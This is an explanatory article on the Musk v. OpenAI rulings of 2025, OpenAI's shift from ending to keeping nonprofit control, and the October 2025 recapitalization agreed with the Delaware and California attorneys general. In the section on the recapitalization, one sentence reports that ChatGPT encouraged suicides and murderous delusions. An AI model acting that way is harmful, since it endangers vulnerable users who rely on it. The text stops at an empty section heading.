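# Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers's Musk v. OpenAI rulings and OpenAI's 2025 restructuring

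## OpenAI's first restructuring plan and the March 2025 order

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a charity. A charity still controlled its business in late 2024, when its directors proposed ending that control. Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, had already sued the company, accusing it of betraying its founding purpose. On 4 March 2025 Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the federal judge in Oakland, California, who was hearing the case, refused to block the restructuring while the case was pending. But she offered Musk an unusually early trial and wrote of the potential for harm if the conversion proved unlawful. Two months later OpenAI dropped the most disputed part of its plan. People who followed the case disagree about how much her rulings influenced that decision.

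### A charity with a business inside it

Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and others founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most economically valuable work better than people do, benefits all of humanity. In its early years the laboratory had no products and relied on donations. *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission* (OpenAI, 2024) reports $137 million in cash donations, less than a third of it from Musk. Gonzalez Rogers put Musk's share at more than $44 million, his lawyer at about $45 million, and reporters at the 2026 trial at $38 million.

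By 2019 OpenAI's leaders had concluded that building AGI would take about $10 billion, far more than donors would give. They created a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money, capped what investors and employees could earn from it, and assigned any profit above the caps to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board also kept control of the subsidiary. Nonprofit control means the power to appoint and remove the for-profit's directors, and therefore final authority over what the business does.

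Investors had no vote, as Meyer (2025) explained in *Why Elon Musk may yet prevail*, so they could not vote on the board's decision to fire Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023. He returned days later under a reconstituted board, and investors told him they did not want to be in that position again. When OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in October 2024, it agreed that the investors could ask for their money back if it had not restructured within two years, according to journalist Garrison Lovely's *What the Headlines Miss About the Latest Decision in the Musk vs. OpenAI Lawsuit*.

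Musk had left OpenAI in February 2018, after a fight with the other founders over who would run it and how it would raise money, and in 2023 he started a competitor, xAI. He sued in a California state court in February 2024, withdrew that suit, and filed a federal complaint on 5 August 2024. By November the complaint had grown to twenty-six claims, and Musk had added xAI and Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI board member, as plaintiffs and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, as a defendant. The central allegation was that Altman and Brockman took Musk's money on the promise that OpenAI would serve the public and enrich nobody. Musk claimed that his donations had created a charitable trust, which is a legal duty to use given property only for a stated charitable purpose.

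### The December 2024 plan

OpenAI published its restructuring plan on 27 December 2024. The for-profit subsidiary would become a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' interests. It would issue ordinary shares, which investors understood and wanted. The nonprofit would exchange its existing interest for some of those shares, at a value set by independent advisers. Most importantly, the PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", while the nonprofit would hire staff to pursue charitable projects in health care, education and science.

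So the PBC was part of the plan from the start, and it remained after OpenAI reversed course in May 2025. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI described continued nonprofit control as an amendment to the change it had announced in December. The dispute was over who would control the for-profit business that OpenAI had run since 2019 and would keep running. The term "for-profit conversion", which nearly everyone used for the dispute, obscures this.

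That mattered so much partly because of who can sue, as Not for Private Gain (2025), a coalition of law professors, former OpenAI employees and nonprofit groups, explained in an open letter in April 2025. Directors of the nonprofit owe a duty to its charitable purpose, and a state attorney general can take them to court over it. Directors of a PBC must consider the public benefit, but only shareholders can sue over how they balance it against profit, and shareholders have an obvious interest in the outcome. The coalition added that no price could make up for losing control. It argued that a charity founded to keep nuclear technology safe would not serve that purpose by selling control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 and spending the proceeds on other good works.

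OpenAI said it needed to restructure because it required more capital than it had imagined, investors at that scale wanted conventional equity, and the existing structure did not let the board directly consider the interests of the people financing the mission. That is a decent argument for issuing ordinary shares but a weaker one for ending nonprofit control, since a charity can control a company that issues ordinary shares. OpenAI's later decision to combine ordinary shares with nonprofit control suggests that it never had to choose between them.

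### Why attorneys general supervise charities

American states make their attorneys general responsible for protecting a charity's beneficiaries because a charity has no specific beneficiary who can sue. A child can sue a trustee who misuses money held for that child, but OpenAI's beneficiaries are all of humanity, and no one person has enough of a personal stake to go to court. Delaware's Supreme Court held in *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991) that the attorney general bears the burden of protecting a charity's beneficiaries, and a California statute gives its attorney general primary responsibility for supervising charitable trusts. OpenAI answered to both officials because, as Local News Matters explained, it has a Delaware charter and a California headquarters.

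The attorneys general of Delaware and California began looking into OpenAI without waiting for Musk's case. Delaware's Kathy Jennings started reviewing the company's plans in October 2024, more than a year before the Delaware Attorney General's *Delaware secures structural reform and action on safety from global AI leader* (2025) announced the outcome. Two months before the March order, Law360's *Delaware Attorney General Discloses Investigation Into OpenAI Organizational Move* (2025) reported that she had told Gonzalez Rogers about the review in a brief. California's Rob Bonta had asked OpenAI for documents.

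For anyone other than the attorney general, the obstacle is standing, the right to bring a particular claim to court. Rose Chan Loui, a specialist in nonprofit law at UCLA, explained who else can sue over a breach of charitable trust in California on 80,000 Hours' *Emergency pod*, a podcast recorded two days after the order. Her list was the charity itself, its members, officers and directors, and anyone with a reversionary, contractual or property interest in the assets. An attorney general can also authorize a private party, called a relator, to sue, but rarely does. Musk was no longer a member, officer or director, and he had asked Bonta for relator status but received no reply. His remaining argument for standing was that he was a settlor, a person whose gift creates a trust.

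### The hearing and the $97.4 billion bid

Because the trial might come after the restructuring was complete, Musk asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that stops someone from acting until the court has tried the case. *Elon Musk says he will be irreparably harmed if OpenAI isn't stopped* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2025) reported that at the hearing on 4 February 2025, Gonzalez Rogers called the case "billionaires vs. billionaires" and thought it a "stretch" to say that Musk himself would suffer irreparable harm. She asked why anyone would give tens of millions of dollars without a written contract. Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, said that the relationship had been "built on trust". "That is just a lot of money" to invest "on a handshake", she replied. But she said it was "plausible" that Musk was telling the truth, and that he would have to testify.

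Six days later Musk and a group of investors offered to buy all of OpenAI's assets for about $97.4 billion. OpenAI's board unanimously rejected the bid, and Musk said he would withdraw it if OpenAI gave up the conversion. OpenAI's lawyers quickly sent the offer letter to the judge as proof that Musk objected to a sale of the charity's assets only when somebody else was buying. Meyer pointed out that if the nonprofit received less than $97.4 billion in cash or shares for its position, an attorney general could cite Musk's offer as evidence that the deal shortchanged the public.

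### What Gonzalez Rogers decided

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's sixteen-page *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025) applies the Supreme Court's standard test. Musk had to show that he would probably win at trial, that without an injunction he would probably suffer irreparable harm (harm that a later judgment cannot repair), that the balance of equities, or fairness between the two sides, favoured him, and that an injunction would serve the public interest. In federal courts in California, a plaintiff who raises only "serious questions" about the merits can still obtain an injunction if the balance of hardships tips sharply in his favour and he meets the requirements on irreparable harm and the public interest.

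The judge easily rejected three of the four requests. Musk and xAI said that OpenAI and Microsoft had barred investors from funding rivals, but they relied mainly on news articles, which the judge treated as hearsay and gave little weight, and xAI had raised more than $11 billion. They also objected to two people with Microsoft ties serving on OpenAI's board, but both had left before the claim was filed. The third rejected request concerned self-dealing, meaning transactions in which a charity's directors have a financial interest. California's statute allows only the attorney general and a short list of insiders and relators to bring that claim, and neither Musk nor Zilis qualified.

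She gave most of her attention to the charitable trust request, in section III.C. The parties agreed that Musk had given the money but disputed the terms, and no contract or gift agreement recorded any. Musk offered emails instead. In June 2015 Altman sent him a plan for OpenAI that included a nonprofit "for the good of the world", and Musk replied, "Agree on all." In March 2016 he answered Brockman's account of the organisation's altruistic aims with "Sounds good." A month later he wrote that the founders had created OpenAI to keep AI out of the control of any one company or person.

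Musk's best exchange is from September 2017, when the founders were arguing about a for-profit structure. Musk told Altman that he would stop funding OpenAI unless it firmly committed to remaining a nonprofit, because otherwise he was "just being a fool" who was paying for someone else's startup. Altman answered that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" This looks much more like a condition and an acceptance than anything from 2015, but it came almost two years after the founding, so it is an awkward basis for a trust over money that Musk had already given. OpenAI also had evidence that Musk himself had considered turning it into a for-profit company.

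Gonzalez Rogers did not accept OpenAI's position that there was no evidence of a commitment. She called the emails "highly suggestive", but they did not by themselves show that Musk would probably win. She considered his likelihood of success "a toss-up", which was not enough for an injunction.

She could have stopped there, but she went on to the other three parts of the test, where her conclusions were all conditional. If a trust existed, preventing a breach would serve the public interest. She cited OpenAI's certificates of incorporation, under which the corporation exists "exclusively for charitable and/or educational purpose" and not for "the private gain of any person". Its technology is to benefit the public, and the corporation is to seek to open-source it "when applicable". She wrote that the public would gain from an injunction to the extent that a transfer to a for-profit structure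 put those aims at risk. If a trust existed and OpenAI was breaching it, the equities would also "certainly tip towards plaintiffs". Altman and Brockman had disavowed any intent to use OpenAI to enrich themselves, so she saw nothing unfair in preserving its corporate form, provided the case moved quickly.

She was blunter on irreparable harm, agreeing that there is "significant and irreparable harm" when the public's money pays for a nonprofit's conversion into a for-profit. This seems hard to reconcile with her "stretch" remark in February and with a footnote in the same order, where she said that Musk's bid undermined his claim of irreparable harm. The most likely explanation is that she thought Musk, who had just tried to buy the assets, would not suffer much, but taxpayers who had subsidised deductible gifts might. Chan Loui found the tax reasoning odd because the deduction had benefited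 Musk, federal tax status is a matter for the Internal Revenue Service, and OpenAI had probably earned little income for the exemption to shelter.

None of this could rescue the request, because she treated all three factors as "derivative of, and dependent on" the first. That probably also disposes of the sliding scale. A strong showing on hardship can make up for a weak one on the merits only where the hardship stands on its own feet, and here it existed only if Musk was right about the trust. (She did not work through the alternative test separately for this claim, so this is an inference.)

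Footnote 11 addresses OpenAI's argument that a mere donor lacked standing to sue. The Second Restatement, an older statement of American trust law, supports that view, but the Third Restatement allows a settlor to enforce a charitable trust. Gonzalez Rogers noted that California authorities were following the Third. For purposes of the motion, she found Musk's standing "sufficient as a settlor" and refused to dismiss the claim for lack of standing.

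She closed by offering to try the charitable trust claim, and perhaps the related contract claims, in the autumn of 2025 if the parties accepted a stay of everything else. She made the offer because of the public interest at stake and because the full case would probably not be ready for trial until 2027 or 2028. The trial took place in 2026.

### How observers read the order

Most outlets, including Law360 in *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* (2025), reported a defeat for Musk. City AM called the ruling "a significant setback" in *Judge rejects Elon Musk's bid to block OpenAI's for-profit shift*. *Federal judge denies Elon Musk's request to block OpenAI for-profit conversion* (O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025) reported that both parties were pleased, OpenAI with the decision and Toberoff with the early trial. Ten days later, in *The court rejects Elon's latest attempt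 to slow OpenAI down* (2025), OpenAI insisted that it planned no nonprofit "conversion" and that the nonprofit would hold a significant stake in the PBC. It did not promise that the nonprofit would control the PBC. OpenAI was still defending the December plan, at least in public.

Several lawyers thought the headlines were wrong. Joseph Grundfest, an emeritus professor at Stanford Law School, told Local News Matters that the judge had concluded there "might well be a charitable trust" and "a serious flaw" in OpenAI's plan, but needed more evidence before taking such an extreme step. His summary is close to what she wrote, though slightly more positive about Musk's case than "toss-up". Geeta Kohli Tewari of Delaware Law School had more doubts about Musk's case. She told Meyer that without a binding contract a donor cannot control a nonprofit's choice to convert, and wondered whether Altman's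 2017 reply was more than an illusory promise.

Lovely made the strongest claim about the ruling, that it was potentially the biggest obstacle yet to OpenAI's plan. He argued that a pending trial would use up part of the two years investors had allowed, and that directors who went ahead after such a warning might be personally liable. Michael Dorff of UCLA told him the ruling was "a big win for Musk". Chan Loui was less worried about the directors, who would have insurance and would lose its protection only if they were reckless. Lovely's point about delay is more convincing, because a claim that is as likely to fail as to succeed is still a problem for a company that has promised investors a new structure by a fixed date.

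The "toss-up" in the order was over whether the emails had created a trust or contract, which is a question about the merits. On standing, Gonzalez Rogers provisionally found for Musk. The order therefore doesn't support Lovely's claim that standing was the main uncertainty and that, had it been clear, the judge would essentially have thought an injunction justified. His mistake is understandable, since the two questions overlap (Musk is a settlor only if there is a trust), and Chan Loui also read the passage as being about Musk's right to sue. But Gonzalez Rogers kept the questions separate. The condition in her key sentences is that a trust existed and that OpenAI was breaching it, which is much more to prove than standing.

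The same mistake weakens an argument that Lovely quotes from an unnamed former OpenAI employee. The employee reasoned that judges usually decide on the narrowest ground, so one who denies a motion for lack of standing but still discusses the merits must be sending a message. But Gonzalez Rogers did not deny this request for lack of standing, and she discussed harm and the public interest because the test she had to apply includes them.

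### What an attorney general could take from it

Chan Loui thought the order also mattered for the attorneys general, who were not asking the judge for anything. Musk's claim had stalled on whether some emails created a trust, but an attorney general would not need the emails. She argued that OpenAI holds charitable assets regardless of what anyone promised Musk, because OpenAI committed them to the public in its founding documents, and that California law treats such assets as held in charitable trust. If so, the order's "if" condition is half met once an attorney general brings the claim, and the judge's remarks about the public interest and the founders' promises resemble arguments the state would make. Chan Loui thought it "very plausible" that Gonzalez Rogers meant to get the attorneys general's attention. Chan Loui also thought they might negotiate conditions for a restructuring, as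 both eventually did, but wondered whether they had the staff and money for a lawsuit.

Little in the text shows that the judge intended this. Lovely wrote that she "repeatedly emphasized" the attorneys general's standing, but the judge mentioned it only when quoting the self-dealing statute. Bonta otherwise appears as an unwilling party to the case and as the official who had not answered Musk's request for relator status.

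The order also did not bind any state official or settle any question for a state court in which one might sue. It left open whether a charitable trust had been breached. Gonzalez Rogers found that an injunction would benefit the public to the extent that the December plan endangered OpenAI's charitable purposes, but she did not find that it endangered them, and she was working from a thin record. In its May letter to Bonta, OpenAI argued that even if all its assets were in charitable trust, they consisted mainly of the nonprofit's equity in the business, which nobody had diverted to private use. It also noted that the parties were still litigating whether Musk's gifts had created an enforceable trust.

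An attorney general could act on the judge's reasoning without taking Musk's side. In April 2025, California Attorney General Bonta denied Musk and Zilis relator status, and OpenAI promptly informed the judge in its *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025). Bonta also declined to join the lawsuit, as Fidelity's *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reported, but continued his own review of the restructuring.

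## The May 2025 decision to keep nonprofit control

Gonzalez Rogers had offered Musk a trial in the autumn of 2025, but it took place later. The two sides disagreed about which claims to try first, so each sent her a proposal, and she adopted OpenAI's. She put the remaining claims on hold and moved the first trial to spring 2026. Daily Journal's *Judge allows key fraud claim in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Microsoft* reported that the case would go to trial in two phases, beginning in 2026.

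With no injunction in place, the new trial date of spring 2026 gave OpenAI about a year to finish restructuring before a jury heard Musk's case. But if Lovely was right that the investors of October 2024 could ask for their money back after two years, a defeat at trial would leave OpenAI only about six months to arrange an alternative.

### Petitions and a rejected brief

On 9 April 2025 OpenAI filed counterclaims against Musk. The same day a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to act against the company. Their main legal argument, which Chan Loui had made a month earlier, was that all of the nonprofit's assets were in charitable trust, whatever anyone had promised Musk. They also said that OpenAI was violating its tax-exempt status and compared its plan to the conversions of nonprofit health providers into for-profit companies in the 1990s. They wanted Bonta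 to stop the restructuring, have the charitable assets properly valued, and give them to charities independent of OpenAI.

Former OpenAI employees tried the court instead. Within a week of the petition they asked Gonzalez Rogers for permission to file a brief supporting Musk, in which they called nonprofit control a "fundamental safeguard" that kept OpenAI from straying from its purpose. She refused on 1 May, on the ground that the brief made factual assertions and did not help her with the legal questions. That was not a judgment on whether the former employees were right. She was deciding whether Musk's allegations, if true, amounted to legal claims, so people who could vouch for the facts had nothing to add yet. (OpenAI later quoted the same brief to Bonta as evidence that its 2019 structure had served the mission well.)

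Goldman (2025) reported on 23 April that more than thirty experts, nine of them former OpenAI employees, had signed an open letter from Not for Private Gain urging Attorneys General Bonta and Jennings to intervene.

OpenAI was also seeking support outside the court. On 15 April it named the advisers to a new commission on its charitable work, including Dolores Huerta, who co-founded the United Farm Workers union, and Robert Ross, a former head of the California Endowment, a health foundation. The commission then asked many organisations for ideas, including all the petitioners. Its task was to consider how the nonprofit could do good in health, education and science. The December plan had left the nonprofit that role, which did not require it to control the business.

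### The order of 1 May

OpenAI and Microsoft had asked the judge to dismiss Musk's claims before trial. In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motions to Dismiss*, Gonzalez Rogers (2025) ruled without oral argument, having cancelled a hearing set for 28 May. The order lists outcomes for seventeen of the twenty-six claims. A weak claim can survive a motion to dismiss because the judge takes the plaintiff's allegations as true at this stage.

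Gonzalez Rogers dismissed Musk's claim for breach of an express contract, meaning one stated in words. Both sides agreed that no single document contained a contract, and she did not accept that Musk's emails with the defendants between 2015 and 2019 together formed one. But she let him argue that an implied contract existed, which a court infers from the parties' conduct.

Musk alleged false advertising, saying that OpenAI's public statements of December 2015 had misled him. The claim failed because, by his own account, he had already agreed to fund the project that June, and his own exhibits showed that he had helped write the statements. The racketeering claims failed because RICO, the federal law they relied on, requires a pattern of specified crimes, and Gonzalez Rogers held that developing technology and setting up subsidiaries were not such crimes. She let Musk rewrite part of the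 racketeering case, but not the express contract or false advertising claims.

Five claims survived against OpenAI, Altman or Brockman. Besides the implied contract, they were:

- unjust enrichment, which means keeping a benefit unfairly at someone else's expense;
- fraud, on the theory that the defendants promised to keep OpenAI a nonprofit in order to get Musk's money, while intending to build a for-profit business that would enrich them;
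- constructive fraud, which involves the breach of a relationship of trust;
- breach of charitable trust.

Gonzalez Rogers rejected the claim that Microsoft had aided the fraud, because the alleged promises ended in early 2019 and Microsoft's involvement began that July. Microsoft still faced claims that it had interfered with Musk's contract, knowingly assisted a breach of the trust, and profited unjustly.

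OpenAI had also argued that the fraud claim came too late. Musk had three years to sue, and Altman had emailed him about the first for-profit entity in 2019, so OpenAI said the deadline passed in 2022. Gonzalez Rogers replied that the email did not relate to OpenAI, Inc., the nonprofit at the centre of the promises Musk said were broken. Learning that a charity has a for-profit subsidiary does not amount to learning that it has abandoned its purpose. She wrote that she could not find the claim too late "on this record", which left OpenAI free to try again with more evidence. OpenAI still argued that Musk had missed the time limit in its closing argument in 2026, as KTVU's *Live updates* reported, and the jury found that he had sued too late. By then the fraud claims were gone, and Fortune (2026) reported just before the trial that only the claims of unjust enrichment and breach of charitable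 trust remained.

Local coverage was much more favorable to Musk than it had been in March. Piedmont Exedra's *Judge's ruling gives Musk green light to press forward* stressed the fraud claims, which were a serious problem for Altman and Brockman personally. But the order added little that affected the restructuring. The charitable trust claim bore most directly on who should control the business, and Gonzalez Rogers dealt with it in a single sentence that referred back to her March ruling. She also repeated that whether OpenAI had made binding promises was a "toss-up". The fraud claims concerned what the founders had said and intended years earlier, which OpenAI could not undo by changing its plans in 2025.

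### What OpenAI changed on 5 May

The following Monday, in *Evolving OpenAI's structure*, OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would continue to oversee and control the business. The rest of the December plan was largely unchanged. The for-profit company would become a PBC with the same mission as the nonprofit, and investors and employees would get ordinary shares with no cap on their returns. The nonprofit would exchange its interest for a large shareholding, in an amount supported by independent financial advisers.

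| | Structure since 2019 | December 2024 plan | May 2025 plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the business | Nonprofit | PBC | Nonprofit |
| Form of the business | Limited liability company | PBC | PBC |
| Investors' returns | Capped | Uncapped | Uncapped |
| Nonprofit's financial interest | A capped stake, plus all profit above the caps | Shares in the PBC | Shares in the PBC |

The last two rows attracted less attention than the first, but they matter. Under the 2019 arrangement, if OpenAI became profitable enough to exceed the caps, everything beyond them belonged to the charity. Under both later plans, the charity would receive only a share of the gains equal to its stake in the company. In a letter to employees, Altman explained that caps had made sense when one company looked likely to dominate AGI, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". This is a strange argument for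 removing them, because if competition keeps profits ordinary, the caps will cost investors nothing. They matter only if OpenAI does extraordinarily well, which is the case they were meant for. OpenAI gave Bonta a better reason, which was that employees and investors wanted shares they could easily understand.

OpenAI did not define control until ten days after the announcement, in its 15 May letter answering the April petition. The nonprofit would have the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors and could remove them at any time, for any reason. Some major decisions, including a change to the mission or a sale of the company, would also need its consent. These powers went well beyond the shareholding that the December plan had offered the nonprofit.

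OpenAI used this new commitment to dismiss much of the petition. It told Bonta that there was no "conversion" and that it was "just not true" that the company proposed to eliminate the nonprofit's control. It argued that since control would not change hands, nobody needed to put a price on it, and Musk's bid was irrelevant to the value of the charity's assets. On tax, it pointed to Mozilla, whose nonprofit foundation controls the for-profit company behind the Firefox browser. These are fair answers to the petition as of 15 May. But the petitioners wrote on 9 April, before OpenAI changed its published plan, which had the PBC running and controlling the business. It was therefore unfair of OpenAI to accuse them of "factual misconceptions" about control.

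### Whether the change was cosmetic

Musk's lawyers called the new plan a "cosmetic restructuring", according to Law360's *Some OpenAI Defenses Nixed In 'Over-Litigated' Musk Suit*. Compared with the December plan, the change was large, because the power to dismiss directors would let the nonprofit govern the company rather than only hold its shares. The lawyers' description fits better when the plan is compared with what Musk objected to, which was the profit-making business that OpenAI had run since 2019 and the people who had grown rich from it. The May plan left that business in place and removed the limit on what it could pay its investors.

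OpenAI in effect answered that the nonprofit had always controlled the business and always would. This addressed the fear that the nonprofit would lose control, but it did little to answer Musk, who said he had funded a charity with no such business. Nonprofit control also depends on the directors being willing to use their powers, which no corporate document can guarantee. OpenAI conceded in the same letter that details remained to be settled, and the two attorneys general secured more specific commitments before the October recapitalization.

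The announcement did not end the lawsuit, as Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025) noted the next day. Musk filed an amended complaint on 22 May. In October, OpenAI (2025) asked the judge for summary judgment (a ruling without a trial) on the charitable trust, unjust enrichment and two fraud claims.

### Why the board reversed itself

Altman and Bret Taylor, who chaired the nonprofit's board, gave nearly identical explanations on 5 May, saying the board had decided after hearing from civic leaders and talking with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. Neither mentioned Musk, though press accounts included his lawsuit among the pressures on the company.

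The attorneys general later gave much the same account as Altman. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) credited the reversal to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) described a year and a half spent investigating the original plan and then the revised one, with "extensive negotiations" during that time.

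All of these people had reasons to leave Musk out. Companies rarely admit that a lawsuit against them is working, and elected officials like to take credit for results. OpenAI still needed both officials' cooperation in May, so it also had reason to thank them publicly. The agreement among their accounts is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, although it would be surprising if both offices had invented their part in a negotiation that OpenAI had acknowledged months earlier.

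Altman and Taylor both testified under oath at the 2026 trial. The Mendocino Voice's (2026) long account of Altman's day on the stand covers the 2017 negotiations, his firing and his honesty, but not why the board changed course in May 2025. Taylor testified that the restructuring was a condition of investments by SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, and Thrive Capital, a venture capital firm, according to JBizNews' *Altman Concludes Testimony in Musk Trial, Denies Nonprofit Promises*. This helps explain why OpenAI restructured, but not why the nonprofit kept control, which if anything investors had reason to dislike after November 2023.

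### Testing the case for the lawsuit

The 1 May order is unlikely to have caused the 5 May announcement, because only one full working day separated them and the decision followed discussions with two state governments. OpenAI could not easily have planned around the ruling, because the hearing was not due until 28 May. However, OpenAI told Bonta that the board made its decision "this month", so the formal vote may well have come after the order. The ruling may have hurried a board that was nearly ready to act, but it gave OpenAI no new reason to keep nonprofit control in particular.

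The March order is a more plausible influence on the decision, since Gonzalez Rogers wrote in it about the harm an unlawful conversion could do. But Jennings didn't need a ruling in Musk's favour to review the plans, and she had started her review on 9 October 2024, almost five months before the order. Her office says that she acted in response to news of OpenAI's plans, and that maintaining the nonprofit's control was one of her three main concerns from the start. Her office gave this account a year later, but in her first comment on the May plan, quoted by Axios, she also said she would check that the nonprofit "retains appropriate control". She hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis & Company to examine the transaction.

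The dates suggest the lawsuit could have had some influence. Musk filed his federal complaint two months before Jennings began her review, and he had first sued in state court even earlier. The March order may also have strengthened the attorneys general in negotiations, as Chan Loui thought it could. But neither office acknowledged this when announcing the result in October, and Bonta had distanced himself from Musk by refusing him relator status and declining to join the case.

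OpenAI also treated Musk and Bonta very differently. It countersued Musk in April and accused him in May of "harassment and misinformation". It was conciliatory with Bonta, even where it could have argued. The petition raised how far California's authority extended over a company incorporated in Delaware, but OpenAI declined to argue the point, citing its "productive cooperation" with both offices. A company may give a regulator what it would never give a rival, even when the rival worries it more, but OpenAI made its concession to the officials who could demand it before the deal closed.

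Investors' deadlines are the best argument that the lawsuit had some influence of its own. OpenAI told Bonta in a letter that many potential investors had declined to join recent funding rounds because of its structure, and that the money it did raise was "conditioned on near-term structure changes". This supports Lovely's report that the October 2024 investors had set conditions, and Taylor's testimony indicates that SoftBank had too. But the letter gives no dates or amounts, so it does not confirm the two-year period or show how much of SoftBank's money was at risk.

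A company in that position has good reason to fear a trial, even one it expects to win. If OpenAI had completed the December plan before spring 2026, Musk could have asked the court to undo the transaction, and investors would have had to weigh that risk before putting in money. Keeping nonprofit control would reduce the risk, though not remove it, by making a breach of charitable trust harder to prove and giving a judge less to undo. OpenAI's lawyers quite plausibly told the board this.

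The same deadlines gave the attorneys general more leverage than they gave Musk. He had already failed to get an injunction, and his best claim, a toss-up, would not reach a jury for a year. Jennings and Bonta could go to court before the restructuring closed, and their case did not depend on Musk's emails. Even if they lost, the delay could cost OpenAI its investors' money. By giving up its plan to end nonprofit control, OpenAI could win their cooperation and still offer investors the ordinary shares they wanted. This did not guarantee their approval, and Jennings responded to the announcement by saying she would review the new plan.

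## The October 2025 recapitalization and the two attorneys general

Jennings and Bonta took almost six more months to finish their reviews. In May, Not For Private Gain (2025) told them that the revised plan "might be a step in the right direction" but that OpenAI had published few details. The negotiations were sometimes hostile. In September, after reports of ChatGPT encouraging suicides and murderous delusions, the two officials sent OpenAI's board a letter, quoted in Lovely's newsletter Obsolete. They called the recent deaths "unacceptable" and said their offices would enforce OpenAI's duty to deploy AI safely. OpenAI gave Bonta notice of the transaction on 10 and 13 October, reached an agreement with him on 27 October, and closed the deal the next day.

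### The new company

A recapitalization replaces one set of ownership interests with another. As OpenAI had planned in May, its for-profit business became a PBC, OpenAI Group PBC, and investors received ordinary shares with no cap on returns. The nonprofit renamed itself the OpenAI Foundation and exchanged its old interest for shares. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26% of the company at closing, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%.

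The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to obtain more shares later if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the warrant covers, so outsiders can't tell whether the Foundation got a fair price for the profits above the old caps. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) also objected that the warrant gives the people overseeing safety a financial reason to prefer speed.

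The percentages have since changed. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion of new investment in February 2026, at a valuation of $730 billion before the investment. If the Foundation still held 26% and bought none of the new shares, its stake would have fallen to about 23%, although it was worth far more than in October.

Microsoft could have blocked the deal, so OpenAI had to satisfy it too. Fortune reported that Microsoft kept access to OpenAI's technology through 2032, including any AGI, and that OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Microsoft's earlier rights had excluded AGI, and OpenAI's nonprofit board was to decide when AGI had arrived. Now an independent panel must verify any announcement that it has. Not For Private Gain called the end of nonprofit governance of AGI "a poignant loss", because the 2019 for-profit was supposed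 to fund it.

### How a 26% owner controls the company

Shareholders normally elect a company's directors, so the owner of 26% could easily be outvoted. OpenAI avoided this by giving the Foundation a special class of shares, called Class N. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the Foundation's power to appoint and remove directors, which OpenAI had promised in May, lasts for as long as it holds this stock. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to:

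- amend its corporate governance guidelines;
- change the part of its charter that states its mission;
- sell the company or its material assets;
- issue more Class N stock;
- create or issue other shares that can vote on directors, with exceptions for an existing class, Class B;
- change its charter or bylaws in a way that particularly harms the holder of the Class N stock.

These approval rights let the Foundation block decisions, but to run the business it relies on the directors it appoints. Not For Private Gain called this "a significant downgrade" from the 2019 structure, in which the nonprofit had management-level control.

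The Foundation's power to remove directors is also not exclusive. Not For Private Gain found that the company's charter lets shareholders remove up to a third of the board in any twelve months by a two-thirds vote. This is difficult in practice because, at the closing percentages, about nine-tenths of the shares not owned by the Foundation would have to favour removal. The Foundation would then choose the replacement. Removal becomes easier as new investors dilute the Foundation's stake.

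### What OpenAI promised

Bonta's MOU and Jennings's Statement of No Objection contain nearly the same commitments, of which Not For Private Gain counted twenty. The company's mission must be identical to the nonprofit's. On safety and security, its directors may consider only that mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This rule, which OpenAI wrote into the company's charter, departs from ordinary PBC law, under which directors balance the two. It does not cover other decisions where profit and mission might conflict, such as lobbying, and OpenAI has not published its definition of "safety and security".

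The Safety and Security Committee remains a committee of the Foundation. It can require safety measures, including halting a model's release, even when the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds for release. Its chair, the Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, sits only on the Foundation's board and attends the company's board meetings as an observer. OpenAI had a year to name at least one more director to serve only on the Foundation's board.

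The company must also give the Foundation access to its research, models and staff without charge. If the two disagree about what the Foundation reasonably needs, the Foundation's board decides. A majority of the company's directors must be independent, though the company's board judges who qualifies. The company must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year.

The Foundation must give Bonta 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a material reduction in the Class N rights, or a move of either headquarters out of California. Jennings obtained similar notice, except for the move. Notice gives a state time to go to court before the change takes effect, but no power to veto it.

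### What the two offices could enforce

The MOU is a signed agreement that ends only if both sides consent in writing. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and the MOU sets no penalties for a breach. Bonta agreed not to object on the basis that OpenAI's information was accurate and complete, that its business did not materially change, that the nonprofit's board approved the deal, and that the terms were financially "fair or reasonable" to the nonprofit. He also expressly reserved all his rights, so OpenAI could not hold him to his promise if it had misled him.

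Jennings issued a statement rather than signing a contract, but the Delaware Department of Justice said she made the commitments a condition of issuing it. She later told the *Financial Times*, as quoted by Not For Private Gain, that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom".

Both officials also kept their existing power to sue a charity's directors for neglecting its purpose. Because the Foundation chooses the company's directors, this power extends indirectly to the company. Not For Private Gain argued that an attorney general could step in if the Foundation kept company directors who were undermining the mission, or if its safety committee let a dangerous model through for commercial reasons. Under the December 2024 plan, the nonprofit would not have had these responsibilities.

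### The lawsuit in the meantime

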